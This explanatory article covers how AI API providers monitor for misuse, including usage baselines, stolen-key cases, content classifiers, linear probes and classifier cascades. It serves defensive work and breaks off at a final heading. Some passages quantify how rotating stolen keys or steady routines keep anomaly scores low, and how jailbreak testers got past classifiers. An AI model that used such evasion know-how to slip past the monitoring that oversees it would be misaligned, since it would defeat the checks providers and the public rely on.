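# How AI companies monitor API use to detect and stop misuse

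## What can a provider see, and what is it looking for?

An application programming interface, or API, lets one company's software use another's over the internet. Companies that run large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, sell access to them this way. A customer's program sends text to the model, which processes it on the provider's computers and sends text back. Coding assistants, customer-service bots and research tools use APIs like these. Because every request passes through the provider's systems, the provider is well placed to notice when somebody uses the model to do harm.

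Much of the concern is about offensive use, meaning the use of a model to attack other people's systems through intrusion, malware or data theft. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, disrupted by the company between December 2025 and August 2026, in which suspected state spies, extortion gangs and political activists used its Claude models for such attacks. One French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, got inside at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. Providers also look for fraud, covert propaganda, weapons work and attempts to copy their models. They have to find all of this misuse among a far larger volume of ordinary use.

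### The path of a request

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant built on a provider's model. When a programmer types in a question, the company's software sends the provider a request containing the question, the conversation so far, the company's standing instructions, the name of the model to use and a list of tools the model may call, such as a command line. The request also includes an API key, a secret string that the provider uses to identify the company's software and bill the company for usage.

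When a request arrives, the provider can record the time and the network address it came from. The API key links the request to an organisation's account, which has contact details, a means of payment and a history. These details reveal more about who is actually making the request in some cases than in others. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company is rolling out identity and business checks for "a few use cases". Without such checks, a provider may know little more than what the account holder typed at sign-up and that the payment went through.

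The provider also sees the text itself, which it must have in readable form, at least briefly, to run the model. That text includes tool calls. To run a command, the model writes it out, the customer's software runs it on another machine, and the result comes back to the model in the next request. The provider can therefore see both the commands and their output, even though the commands don't run on its own computers. This matters a good deal for cyberattacks. For example, Anthropic could report that a Russian espionage group had Claude run commands on victims' systems, harvest credentials and move from one machine to the next.

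Finally, a provider can see billing records. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API*, which lets customers check their own spending, gives a fair idea of what these records contain. They include counts of tokens (the fragments of text in which providers measure use), with separate figures for input, cached input and output, and customers can break the counts down by key, model and workspace, minute by minute. They also include counts of how often customers use tools that Anthropic runs, such as web search. The figures usually appear within five minutes. Customers want them for budgeting, but they could also show that a key has suddenly started being used at night.

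OpenAI's *Your data* states that the company keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and that these may include prompts, replies and the outputs of its classifiers. It treats account details, usage statistics and billing as separate "system data". Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider does not store prompts and replies after processing them. For these customers, an investigator may have usage statistics but not the text.

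### What stays out of view

The programmer in the example and the coding assistant's other users have no accounts with the provider, and all their requests can arrive under one key. Providers have tried to distinguish such users by asking customers to label their traffic. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, a "safety identifier", a stable string for each end user made by hashing (scrambling) a username or email address so that OpenAI does not learn it. Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes a fuller scheme, in which a customer registers the people or companies it serves and names the relevant one on each request. Anthropic's *List User Profiles* lists fields including country, account status, a hashed email address and a marker that separates an individual user of a product from a company buying resold access. Anthropic does not verify these details. The labels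 help when an honest customer has a few bad users, but hardly at all when the customer is complicit in the misuse.

A provider also cannot see what users do with its model's output after the reply is sent. If an attacker copies finished malware out of the session and launches it by hand, the provider has a record of the model writing it but not of the launch. Anthropic says it loses visibility into propaganda campaigns once they go live, and its investigators then depend on public reporting, open-source research and data from other platforms.

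A provider also can't see what attackers do with other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that the company was increasingly finding attackers who appeared to use several models. In one case, which Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) also covered, a cluster of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to work on automating phishing that they planned to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Axios added that Anthropic had separately flagged an actor that OpenAI disrupted, so each company had seen part of the same operation.

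Providers cannot see what attackers do with models running on their own hardware. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, predicted that by the following year threat actors would be running their models locally and providers would lose sight of them. That has not entirely happened, since Anthropic was still finding serious operations on its service in August 2026. But the cases a provider finds are a poor test of the prediction, because they don't include the attackers who have left its service.

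### Whose credentials?

What the provider can make of the traffic depends heavily on how the attacker got access.

When attackers use their own account, the sign-up details, payments, addresses and past sessions on file are all theirs, with no legitimate traffic to hide their activity. But the provider also has no legitimate history to compare that activity with, so an account that has been used only for attacks since its first day will look consistent. Some operators also disguise their records. Anthropic found propagandists using VPNs (services that mask a network address), foreign phone numbers and a rotating stock of accounts.

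With a stolen key, by contrast, the account is genuine, somebody reputable pays for it, and it may have years of normal use behind it. Anthropic says a thief gains something to resell, computing at another's expense, and cover, because the activity appears under the legitimate owner's name. The French-speaking activist ran an entire month-long campaign on stolen keys, using software that rotated among them and mixed the attack traffic with the owners' own. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks. If anything reveals such a thief, it is that the key starts being used for things its owner never did. Thieves also take session tokens, the temporary credentials that keep a user or program logged in.

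A proxy reseller is a service that passes its customers' requests to a provider through accounts or keys it controls, often fraudulent or stolen ones. The provider may therefore see requests from many unrelated people under one credential, and one person's requests spread across many credentials. The resellers that Anthropic describes add newly stolen keys and tokens as the old ones run out. The best-documented users of such services use them to train rival models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes three campaigns that did this with Claude's replies, using fraudulent accounts and proxy services. The company traced them partly by correlating network addresses.

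These categories overlap. A Russian-speaking group that broke into an AI vendor switched from its own keys to the victim's as soon as it had them, and continued the same attack. Another group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' Anthropic logins and sold them to other resellers. Anthropic would not have seen those customers' requests, only the later use of their stolen accounts.

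### Four measures, two speeds

Providers have four main measures against misuse. They can compare a customer's new traffic with a usage baseline, which is a statistical description of that customer's normal traffic. They can use a content classifier, a model that scores requests, replies or both for prohibited content. They can link accounts, for instance through shared network addresses, and treat what look like many customers as one operator. They can also revoke a key, token or account so that it stops working.

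Some checks run while the request is still in progress. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are Claude models, prompted or specially trained to detect misuse. If one detects a likely attempt to produce malware, the system can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes escalating measures for GPT-5 and later models. OpenAI may hold back a reply while it runs further checks, and it may block a single end user's identifier. An organisation whose requests repeatedly score as high-risk gets an error and a warning email, then loses access if such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. The page links identifier blocking to suspicious biology and chemistry activity, so the same measures may not apply to hacking.

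Providers also review activity hours or weeks later. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account, to find conduct that looks bad only in aggregate. It also compares spikes in activity with typical use. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, uses classifier results to look for recurring patterns, according to its *Abuse monitoring*. Human investigators then take over. Their leads can also come from outside the traffic, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists outside partners and open sources among them. The company's case against a pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from a group that tracks the Wagner mercenaries. Later review can draw on far more evidence than a classifier has in mid-reply, but it happens after the attacker has received the reply.

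### Why most alarms are false

Both kinds of monitoring run into the same piece of arithmetic, and it needs three definitions. The true positive rate is the share of offensive sessions that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate sessions that it wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is really misuse. An investigator with a queue of flags wants to know something else, namely what share of the flags are right. Write b for the base rate, t for the true positive rate and f for the false positive rate, and Bayes' theorem gives

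share of flags that are right = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

In an invented example, 100 of 10 million sessions are offensive, so b is 1 in 100,000. An excellent detector catches 99% of the offensive sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest, but that 0.1% is about 10,000 sessions. A second check then reviews all the flagged sessions, keeping 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

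| | Offensive sessions | Legitimate sessions | Share that are offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the detector | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| After the second check | about 94 | about 100 | about 48% |

If each flag takes ten minutes to review, the detector alone would give investigators nearly 1,700 hours of work, almost all of it spent on innocent people. The second check reduces that to a little over 32 hours. A provider might also prefer to delay a reply on a first suspicion and leave closing accounts for later, because ten thousand wrongful bans would be far more serious than ten thousand short delays.

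Software that watches computer networks for break-ins has the same problem, which Axelsson (1999) worked through in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson assumed a small installation producing a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, the rate in the invented case, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson expected that the person on duty would learn to ignore all the alarms if they were this unreliable.

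A false-positive rate of 0.1% is generous. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe, a small classifier that works from the main model's internal activations instead of its text. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages when they set it to flag at most 5% of benign sessions. At those rates, the invented case would produce about 500,000 false flags, and about one flag in 5,400 would be correct. That is surely too pessimistic as a forecast, because the researchers calibrated the probe on deliberately difficult benign sessions, and everyday traffic should trigger it less often. They also scored passages, while the example counts whole sessions, but the gap between 5% and 0.1% is still large.

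Results are similar for a related problem, detecting AI agents that an outsider has hijacked. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) includes a detector that, given one attacked session and one clean one, ranks the attacked one higher about 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions are attacked, about one in 13 of its alerts is correct. If 0.1% are attacked, about one in 250 is.

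Nearly everything in the invented case therefore depends on the second check. The figure of 100 remaining false flags holds only if the two checks are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to err on a legitimate session the detector has wrongly flagged than on any other legitimate session. That is a strong assumption, because many of the detector's 10,000 false flags will fall on people whose honest work resembles an attack, such as security staff probing their own company's network, and that resemblance may well cause the second check to err too. If the second check kept 20% of the false flags instead of 1%, about 2,000 would remain and fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct.

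In the study of hijacked agents, three of the detectors wrongly flagged the harder clean cases more often than the easy ones. This suggests that their errors were not independent, though it does not prove that they failed on the same sessions. Shared mistakes seem even more likely when a provider has one language model reread text that another has flagged, particularly if both models come from the same family.

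Dependence between the checks does less harm for true flags, because an attack blatant enough to trip the detector will probably trip the second check too. Checks that use different evidence, such as the text for one and the account's history or network addresses for the other, should be closer to independent, but they will not be fully independent. A firm hired to test clients' defences may send alarming text in sudden bursts, at odd hours and from rented servers, and could fail all of these checks without having done anything wrong.

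## Can a customer's normal usage reveal a stolen key or an attacker?

A thief with a stolen API key will probably use the account differently from its owner, and comparing new activity with the account's normal usage is meant to reveal the difference. The same comparison might also catch a legitimate customer who starts carrying out attacks.

According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it is hard to detect the theft of a business customer's credentials without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour. The service it announces analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen or leaked credentials, and sends the flags to the customer. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists separate alerts for a volume of requests and replies that does not fit past usage, for requests with unfamiliar client software, network addresses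 or login methods, and for an application that calls a tool in an unexpected way.

Microsoft gives no formulas or error rates for these alerts, and there are few published measurements of how well baselines work on model APIs. The calculations below therefore apply standard methods from fraud and intrusion detection to invented customers.

### Building a baseline

The first step is to choose features, the quantities to track. These can include volume (counted in requests or tokens), hours of activity, the networks that requests come from, the models requested, the length of inputs and replies, the mix of tool calls, and the topics. Usage records and connection logs can supply most of these, but sorting requests by topic requires their text. *Living Off the LLM* (2025) recommends alerts on unusual access times and volumes, and on excessive requests for code. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026)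 found that users who send similar numbers of requests can differ greatly in how their traffic divides between input and output, so length is worth tracking separately from volume.

Each customer needs a separate baseline. *ServeGen* (2025) examined traffic from 2,412 clients of a model-serving system and found that 29 of them sent 90% of the requests. A single limit for all customers, if low enough to catch a thief on a small account, would constantly flag the large ones. The study also found that individual clients behaved fairly stably, which a baseline depends on, although the request rates of the largest ones fluctuated.

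The next step is to choose a rolling window, such as the last 30 days, and calculate the average and standard deviation of each feature over it. The standard deviation measures how far a typical day strays from the average. Each new day then gets a z-score:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the day's value, m the average and s the standard deviation. A z-score of 2 means the day's value was two standard deviations above average. The system raises an alert when the score passes a threshold, often 3. Normal usage can also rise and fall in weekly and monthly cycles, so Auth0's *LLMjacking and the Hidden Cost of a Stolen API Key* (2026) advises customers to build their baselines across different periods. This keeps a regular month-end rush from looking like a theft.

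Palo Alto Networks' *Potential denial of wallet abusing AI services* documents one commercial detector, which raises an alert when requests to a model suddenly spike ("denial of wallet" means running up somebody's bill). The detector has a training period of 30 days, an activation period of 14 days and a test period of 10 minutes. The company rates the basic alert as low severity, presumably because many spikes are innocent.

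If daily volume followed a bell curve, an innocent customer would exceed a threshold of 3 on about one day in 740, or once every two years. A provider with 100,000 such customers would therefore get about 135 false alarms a day from that one feature, and 24 times as many if it tested every hour. Real traffic has more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so the true figures would be higher. Because of this base-rate problem, a baseline is more useful for choosing what to examine next than for deciding whom to ban. That examination could follow an approach from intrusion detection. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of security logs, describes LogRAG, a system in which a language model reassesses entries that another detector has marked as anomalous.

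### Three thousand extra requests

Suppose a company runs a customer-service chatbot that averages 40,000 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 6,000. An intruder steals its key and adds 3,000 requests a day, spread evenly around the clock, to have the model run commands on other people's computers. Average volume rises to 43,000, a z-score of 0.5, and nearly a third of ordinary days are busier than that. On an average day, the intruder could add 18,000 requests before reaching the threshold of three standard deviations.

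Other features can expose the same traffic.

| Feature | Normal value | Standard deviation | With the intruder | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 40,000 | 6,000 | 43,000 | 0.5 |
| Requests between 2 and 3 a.m. | 50 | 20 | 175 | about 6 |
| Share of requests using a command line | 2% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | about 23 |
| Requests from networks new to this customer | 0 | 0 | 3,000 | undefined |

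The last row has no z-score because the formula would divide by zero. Instead, a simple rule triggers an alert when a request comes from a network the customer has never used.

These results depend heavily on the customer. If the victim sold a coding assistant, and 60% of its requests normally used a command line with a standard deviation of 4 points, the intruder would raise the share only to 62.8%, a z-score of 0.7. An attacker using a software company's key is therefore harder to detect, because the company's normal traffic already looks somewhat like an attack.

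Averaging over many days smooths out the noise, so a small but steady excess should eventually show, though more slowly than one might expect. If the days are independent and the old average is known exactly, the z-score of the average over n days is 0.5 × √n, which takes 36 days to reach 3.

Scoring features one at a time also misses odd combinations. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard statistical measure, scores several features together:

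D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Now x is the list of the day's values and m the list of averages. S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features move together. For two features with z-scores z₁ and z₂ and correlation r, the formula reduces to

D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose the chatbot's replies average 20 million tokens a day, with a standard deviation of 3 million, and the daily total has a correlation of 0.95 with the number of requests. The intruder asks for long programs and adds 6 million tokens. The z-scores are 0.5 for requests and 2 for tokens, and neither alone would set off an alarm. Together they give a D² of about 24, because on ordinary days the token total hardly ever rises that far without a similar rise in requests. Under a bell-curve model, a D² at least that high would occur on roughly one ordinary day in 170,000.

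Use from a new network can reveal a stolen key before there is any volume of use to measure. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), the security blogger hrbrmstr described planting fake cloud credentials on decoy machines. Over six days, somebody stole 53 of them and, within ten seconds of each theft, tried them on the cheapest model available through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. A test request like that costs almost nothing and would not affect any volume score. The fake credentials also have the simplest possible baseline, since they have no legitimate use and any use means they were stolen.

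With real customers, network location is a weaker signal. Microsoft offers ready-made detections for "impossible travel", in which a user appears in two places too far apart to travel between in the time available. But Okta, a company that manages logins for businesses, found that tools for using stolen sessions let thieves set up proxies that defeat such checks. Okta also notes that attackers can route traffic through home internet connections with no bad history, and that blocking this traffic is risky. Honest customers also change networks. Microsoft warns in its documentation that valid requests may trigger its access alert if they differ enough from the earlier pattern, as they might when a company moves to a new cloud host.

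### When the bill gives it away

A small customer is in the opposite position to the chatbot company. Maruccia reported in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month on AI services ran up $82,000 in charges in two days in February 2026. One of them said on Reddit that somebody had stolen their Google Cloud key and used it mostly for Gemini models. Their normal spending was about $6 a day. Even if the standard deviation had been as high as $6, spending $41,000 in a day would have a z-score of about 6,800.

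Larger organisations have had such bills too. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), an article for Okta, describes a software architect who opened a bill in April for $25,000 of usage he had not authorised, and an organisation that owed nearly $1 million before it discovered and contained the fraud. Unit 42, the threat-research team at Palo Alto Networks, reports a loss of about the same size, possibly the same case, in which thieves connected exposed credentials to a proxy reseller within minutes. This kind of theft is commonly called LLMjacking. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases handled by Mandiant, its incident-response business. Fraudulent charges in some of those cases passed $100,000 in a single day, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026). Muncaster (2026) gives the upper figure in the headline *LLMJacking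 is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

A bill is a crude and often slow way to detect a stolen key. Unit 42 points out that many providers set no limit on an account's tokens and charge at the end of a billing cycle, so the victim may not learn of the theft until the thief has used an enormous number of tokens. Usage figures can reach a customer within minutes, but they only help if someone is checking them. According to Okta, some providers detect the abuse themselves, log the affected users out and remove their payment cards.

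A customer using free credits may not receive a bill that could reveal a stolen key. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported that attackers stole one of its keys in March 2026 and used it for three weeks. They consumed about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. Staff were used to heavy token use and strange errors because METR's evaluations normally produce both. The internal dashboard also did not show everyone the requests that the provider rejected for exceeding its rate limit. METR eventually recognised that a large increase in usage was not part of any evaluation and alerted the AI company.

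In the terms of the formula, METR's standard deviation was so large that $600,000 of theft took three weeks to stand out.

### A month on other people's keys

A customer's bill can expose a thief who uses a stolen key as much as possible. Auth0 expects most thieves to do this because they fear losing access, but it warns that "low and slow" abuse may go unnoticed. A reseller has every reason to use up a key quickly, but an attacker who wants to hide behind the customer's account, which is the more worrying case for offensive use, has reason to use it sparingly.

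The clearest example is the month-long campaign by the French-speaking activist, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50029. In the spring of 2026, the activist targeted European political parties, media outlets, think-tanks and the software companies that serve them. The stolen keys came from containers (packaged software) that developers had published with their credentials still inside. The activist's own software found the keys, checked that they worked and rotated among them.

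Rotating among keys makes an intruder harder to detect. Anthropic does not give the number of keys or the volume on each, but suppose the intruder in the invented example spread the 3,000 daily requests evenly over ten keys like the chatbot company's. Each key would carry 300 extra requests a day, a z-score of 0.05, and averaging would take 3,600 days, or nearly ten years, to reach the threshold.

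The activist had Claude develop and debug an attack on WordPress, the widely used website software, that created an administrator account without a password and worked on at least four sites. Other agents scouted targets before and after break-ins and reviewed code for weaknesses. The activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign-management platform, and used Claude to build a search engine for exposing people linked to the targeted movement, loaded with tens of millions of rows of personal data. Few legitimate owners of those keys can have had a history of such work, so a baseline of topics or tool calls might well have detected it where volume could not. Anthropic reports that it disrupted the campaign but doesn't say what first drew its attention or whether any of the owners noticed.

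Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for three weeks, which fits the same pattern. Including METR's, that makes three thefts that lasted weeks. Three cases are too few to establish a typical duration, and the count would miss anyone who stayed better hidden, but they show that a stolen key can keep working for weeks in ordinary use.

### What customers can do

Customers have a strong incentive to watch their own keys. Unit 42 finds that victims can do very little to get their money back, and the Mexican developers said Google had not offered to adjust their bill.

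The simplest protection is a spending limit. Okta says that OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers let customers cap a key's usage. A $500 cap, enforced promptly, would have saved the Mexican team more than $81,000. But when a thief uses up the allowance, the customer's own service stops too, so a business may prefer a high cap with an alert that goes off earlier. Unit 42 recommends basing that alert on an established baseline. Neither the cap nor the alert would help much against the chatbot company's intruder, who adds only 7.5% to the number of requests and would never reach a cap set at double the normal level.

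Limits also work only if they are set and stay in place. METR could not set one on its stolen key at the time, and has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible. A thief who steals only a key cannot change the owner's limits, but one who takes over a developer's privileged account may be able to remove them, switch off alerts and create new keys. Unit 42 therefore advises companies to review which accounts can make these changes.

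Baselines are more precise when each job has its own key. Auth0 recommends separate keys partly because unusual use can then be traced to one job instead of blending into the general traffic. If the chatbot company split its 40,000 requests evenly among ten unrelated jobs, each key would carry 4,000 requests with a standard deviation of about 1,900. An extra 3,000 requests on one key would then score 1.6 instead of 0.5, which is still below the threshold. The bigger benefit is probably that each key has a narrow range of expected uses, so a single command-line call on a key meant for translating product descriptions would be suspicious.

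Customers can get some of the same benefit by labelling requests. Microsoft lets them attach the end user's identity and the application's name, so an investigator can check whether suspicious behaviour is normal for that application. This would help a security-testing firm whose legitimate work triggers the other alarms.

The strongest of these measures is to restrict a key to a list of approved network addresses, which works without detecting the thief. Kirk notes that a stolen credential then fails when used from any other address. For a company whose requests all come from a few fixed servers, this is easy to set up and would stop most thieves. It works less well for a company whose software runs on laptops or on cloud machines whose addresses keep changing.

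### Where baselines fail

New accounts have no history to compare against. Palo Alto Networks' spike detector has a 14-day activation period, and one of Microsoft's alerts, for unusual sensitive data in replies, doesn't trigger on new resources "for a certain period of time". Attackers can exploit this gap by opening new accounts. Okta describes a reseller called Poison Claude that pooled accounts carrying $100 of free cloud credit. If someone uses up the credit and abandons the account, it may not last two weeks. Fraudsters also let accounts age to make them look legitimate. A provider can instead compare a new customer with similar ones, as fraud analysts do with new cardholders. But the clients in *ServeGen* varied so much in volume, burstiness and request length that a group of "similar" customers would have to cover a wide range of usage.

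Irregular traffic weakens a baseline even for long-standing customers. *Shift Parallelism* (2025), a study of how to run models efficiently, describes highly bursty traffic from coding agents that send a few requests at a time in a repeating loop, combined with batch jobs that send thousands to millions at once. One burst can then keep later ones from setting off an alarm. If a batch job brings the chatbot company's total to 200,000 requests one day, the 30-day standard deviation rises from 6,000 to about 29,000. The alarm level rises from 58,000 requests a day to about 133,000 and stays there until the job drops out of the window a month later. Using the median instead of the average, with a matching measure of spread, largely fixes this because one extreme day barely moves a median, though the batch job itself would still set off a false alarm.

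Normal usage also drifts as customers grow, launch products and switch models, so the provider has to keep updating the baseline, and the updates will include any intruder's traffic. After an intruder has sent 3,000 extra requests a day for 30 days, the chatbot company's daily average is 43,000 and the intruder's traffic counts as normal use. The provider could keep an older baseline frozen for comparison. But a customer whose legitimate use grew by 10% a month would trigger an alert against the frozen baseline in the fourth month. The provider would then have to decide whether to accept the new level as normal, again at the risk of including an intruder's traffic. Confirming changes with the customer might resolve some of these cases, but it would take many emails.

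None of these fixes helps when the customer is the attacker. Anthropic's investigators described a Chinese-speaking espionage group that ran vulnerability research around the clock. It also scheduled thirteen AI agents to download material from sources that included publicly accessible US military websites. Such traffic could produce an unusually stable baseline, with each day closely resembling the one before, so the score might stay near zero for as long as the group kept working.

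## How do content classifiers work, and what do disguised requests get past them?

Spies who keep a steady routine can make their usage statistics look normal, but they still have to tell the model what they want. A content classifier analyzes the text of each request and needs no account history, so it can catch an attacker on the first day of a new account.

Text is limited as evidence of misuse because attackers can easily reword a request and honest security work often reads exactly like an attack. Engineers have made good progress against rewording, but better classifiers do much less to help distinguish honest security work from attacks.

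### From a written policy to a trained model

Anthropic's method starts with what the company calls a constitution, a set of plain-language rules about what a model may help with. In Anthropic's example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly restricted class under the chemical weapons treaty.

Rules about hacking have to make finer distinctions. In the summer of 2026, after releasing its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic published the four categories it trains its cybersecurity classifiers to tell apart. In this list, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and penetration testing is an attempted break-in that the target has agreed to.

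| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, hiding from security software, removing stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving between machines on a network | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
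| Benign | Debugging, patching, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

A language model then turns the rules into training data by writing many example conversations, each labeled as allowed or forbidden. The most useful examples are probably those near the boundary between the two. For the malware rule, they might include a request to write a program that steals passwords and a request to explain how one found on an office computer works.

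Developers then train a classifier on the labelled examples. They usually start from a small language model, which already handles text well. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used versions of Claude Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The trained classifier gives each text a score, and the developers choose a threshold above which the system acts. The researchers ran their classifier on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and chose the threshold at which it would refuse 0.1% of them. Testers then try to break the system, and their successes show which rules or examples need improvement.

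Changing the policy means repeating most of these steps. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including many harmless ones. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to detail which harmless uses were allowed, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. They also checked that it still generally triggered on dangerous research. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model fell by about 85%.

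### Question, answer or both

An input classifier scores the prompt before the model starts to answer. It can stop a harmful request without using computation on a reply, but it can't take the reply into account. An output classifier scores the reply as the model produces it. It can catch harmful text however the user got the model to write it, as long as the text is recognisably harmful on its own.

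Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, in 2025, used one of each to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards. Jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers in place. Cunningham and colleagues report a 23% increase in computing costs and a refusal rate of 0.38% on real traffic, and write that both limited the system's practical use.

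Scoring the question and the answer separately also lets some misuse through. A reply in an agreed code may look harmless to an output classifier, even though anyone who had read the question would understand it. An exchange classifier catches much of this misuse. It scores the prompt first, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it, each time taking the whole conversation into account.

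Cunningham and colleagues compared the two designs by having testers look for a single method that would get past the classifiers and draw detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of the eight questions, it drew answers that scored at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against separate input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is about half the rate.

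With so few discoveries, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. The time testers needed also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to beat, though this evidence is weak too. Testers found four methods that worked on all eight questions against the older design, taking an average of 27 hours to find each one. They found only one such method against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

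### Screening everything cheaply

The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older pair. A cascade reduces the cost by having a cheap classifier screen everything and pass only suspicious cases to a more expensive one. If the cheap stage costs c₁ per exchange, the expensive stage costs c₂, and the cheap stage passes on a share p of the traffic, then

average cost = c₁ + p × c₂

In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. The average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the second stage on everything. The first stage can flag traffic readily because a false flag there only leads to another check. Testers found high-risk vulnerabilities in this system at the same rate as in the plain exchange classifier, 5 in 569,000 queries. But some experts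 working outside the bounty programme, with substantial effort and automated tools, found methods that worked on all the questions.

The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's cost, so the obvious way to save more is to make it cheaper. This is where probes come in. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, its internal activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

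score = σ(wᵀx + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Training sets w and b so that harmful text scores near 1. The main model has already computed x to write its reply, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition per activation. With 10,000 activations, that is about 20,000 operations per token, compared with around 2 billion for a separate classifier with a billion parameters.

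Training a probe is harder than running one because the labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token so that the system can stop a reply partway through. A single high score could then wrongly flag a harmless conversation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over a sliding window of tokens during training, so that only a sustained run of high scores counts as harmful. They also gave the most relevant tokens more weight in training, so that the probe isn't penalised for giving low scores to the harmless opening of an exchange that later turns harmful.

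Their final system runs a linear probe on all traffic. When the probe's score is suspicious, a second stage combines it with the score from a separate text classifier. The two seem to pick up different signals, which makes shared mistakes less likely. In a trial on real traffic, where the system could not act, it flagged 0.05%. That figure includes any real attacks, so the system flagged at most about 0.05% of harmless traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no single method got answers to all eight questions that were comparable in detail to an unguarded model's.

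The final system uses less than 1/40 of the compute of the original exchange classifier. If the 2025 system's 23% overhead is a fair starting point, the new overhead is about 23% × 1.5 / 40, or a little under 1% of the compute used to run the main model.

These results are for questions about weapons of mass destruction. Harmful hacking requests are harder to classify because they closely resemble defensive ones and somewhat resemble ordinary programming. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect offensive hacking prompts sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model.

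The researchers' main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One reason is that simple averaging dilutes the score of a short request in a long document. Suppose an attacker hides a 50-token request in a 10,000-token document, and a probe gives each token of the request a score of +5 and every other token −1. The average is −0.97, almost the same as the −1 a clean document would get. The researchers' preferred design takes weighted averages over short windows, ten tokens long by default, and keeps the highest, which would be +5 in this example. The drawback is that a long innocent document contains thousands of windows, any one of which might score high by accident.

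Kramár and colleagues then combined a probe with a language model in a cascade that has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. For a probe score s:

- if s ≤ τ₁, allow the request
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, ask the language model to decide
- if s ≥ τ₂, flag the request

The probe decides the clear cases, and the language model handles only the uncertain ones that fall between the thresholds. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more requests to the language model and raises the cost. The best probes alone performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to act as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending about 8% of cases to a language model led to fewer errors than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. One combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

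The two companies' cascades differ in how much they rely on the probe. In Anthropic's system, a suspicious score always leads to a second check. Under Google's two-threshold rule, a high enough score is final, so a mistakenly high score blocks an honest customer without a check by a more capable system. Google has put probes like these into production on Gemini.

### How a threshold becomes a safety margin

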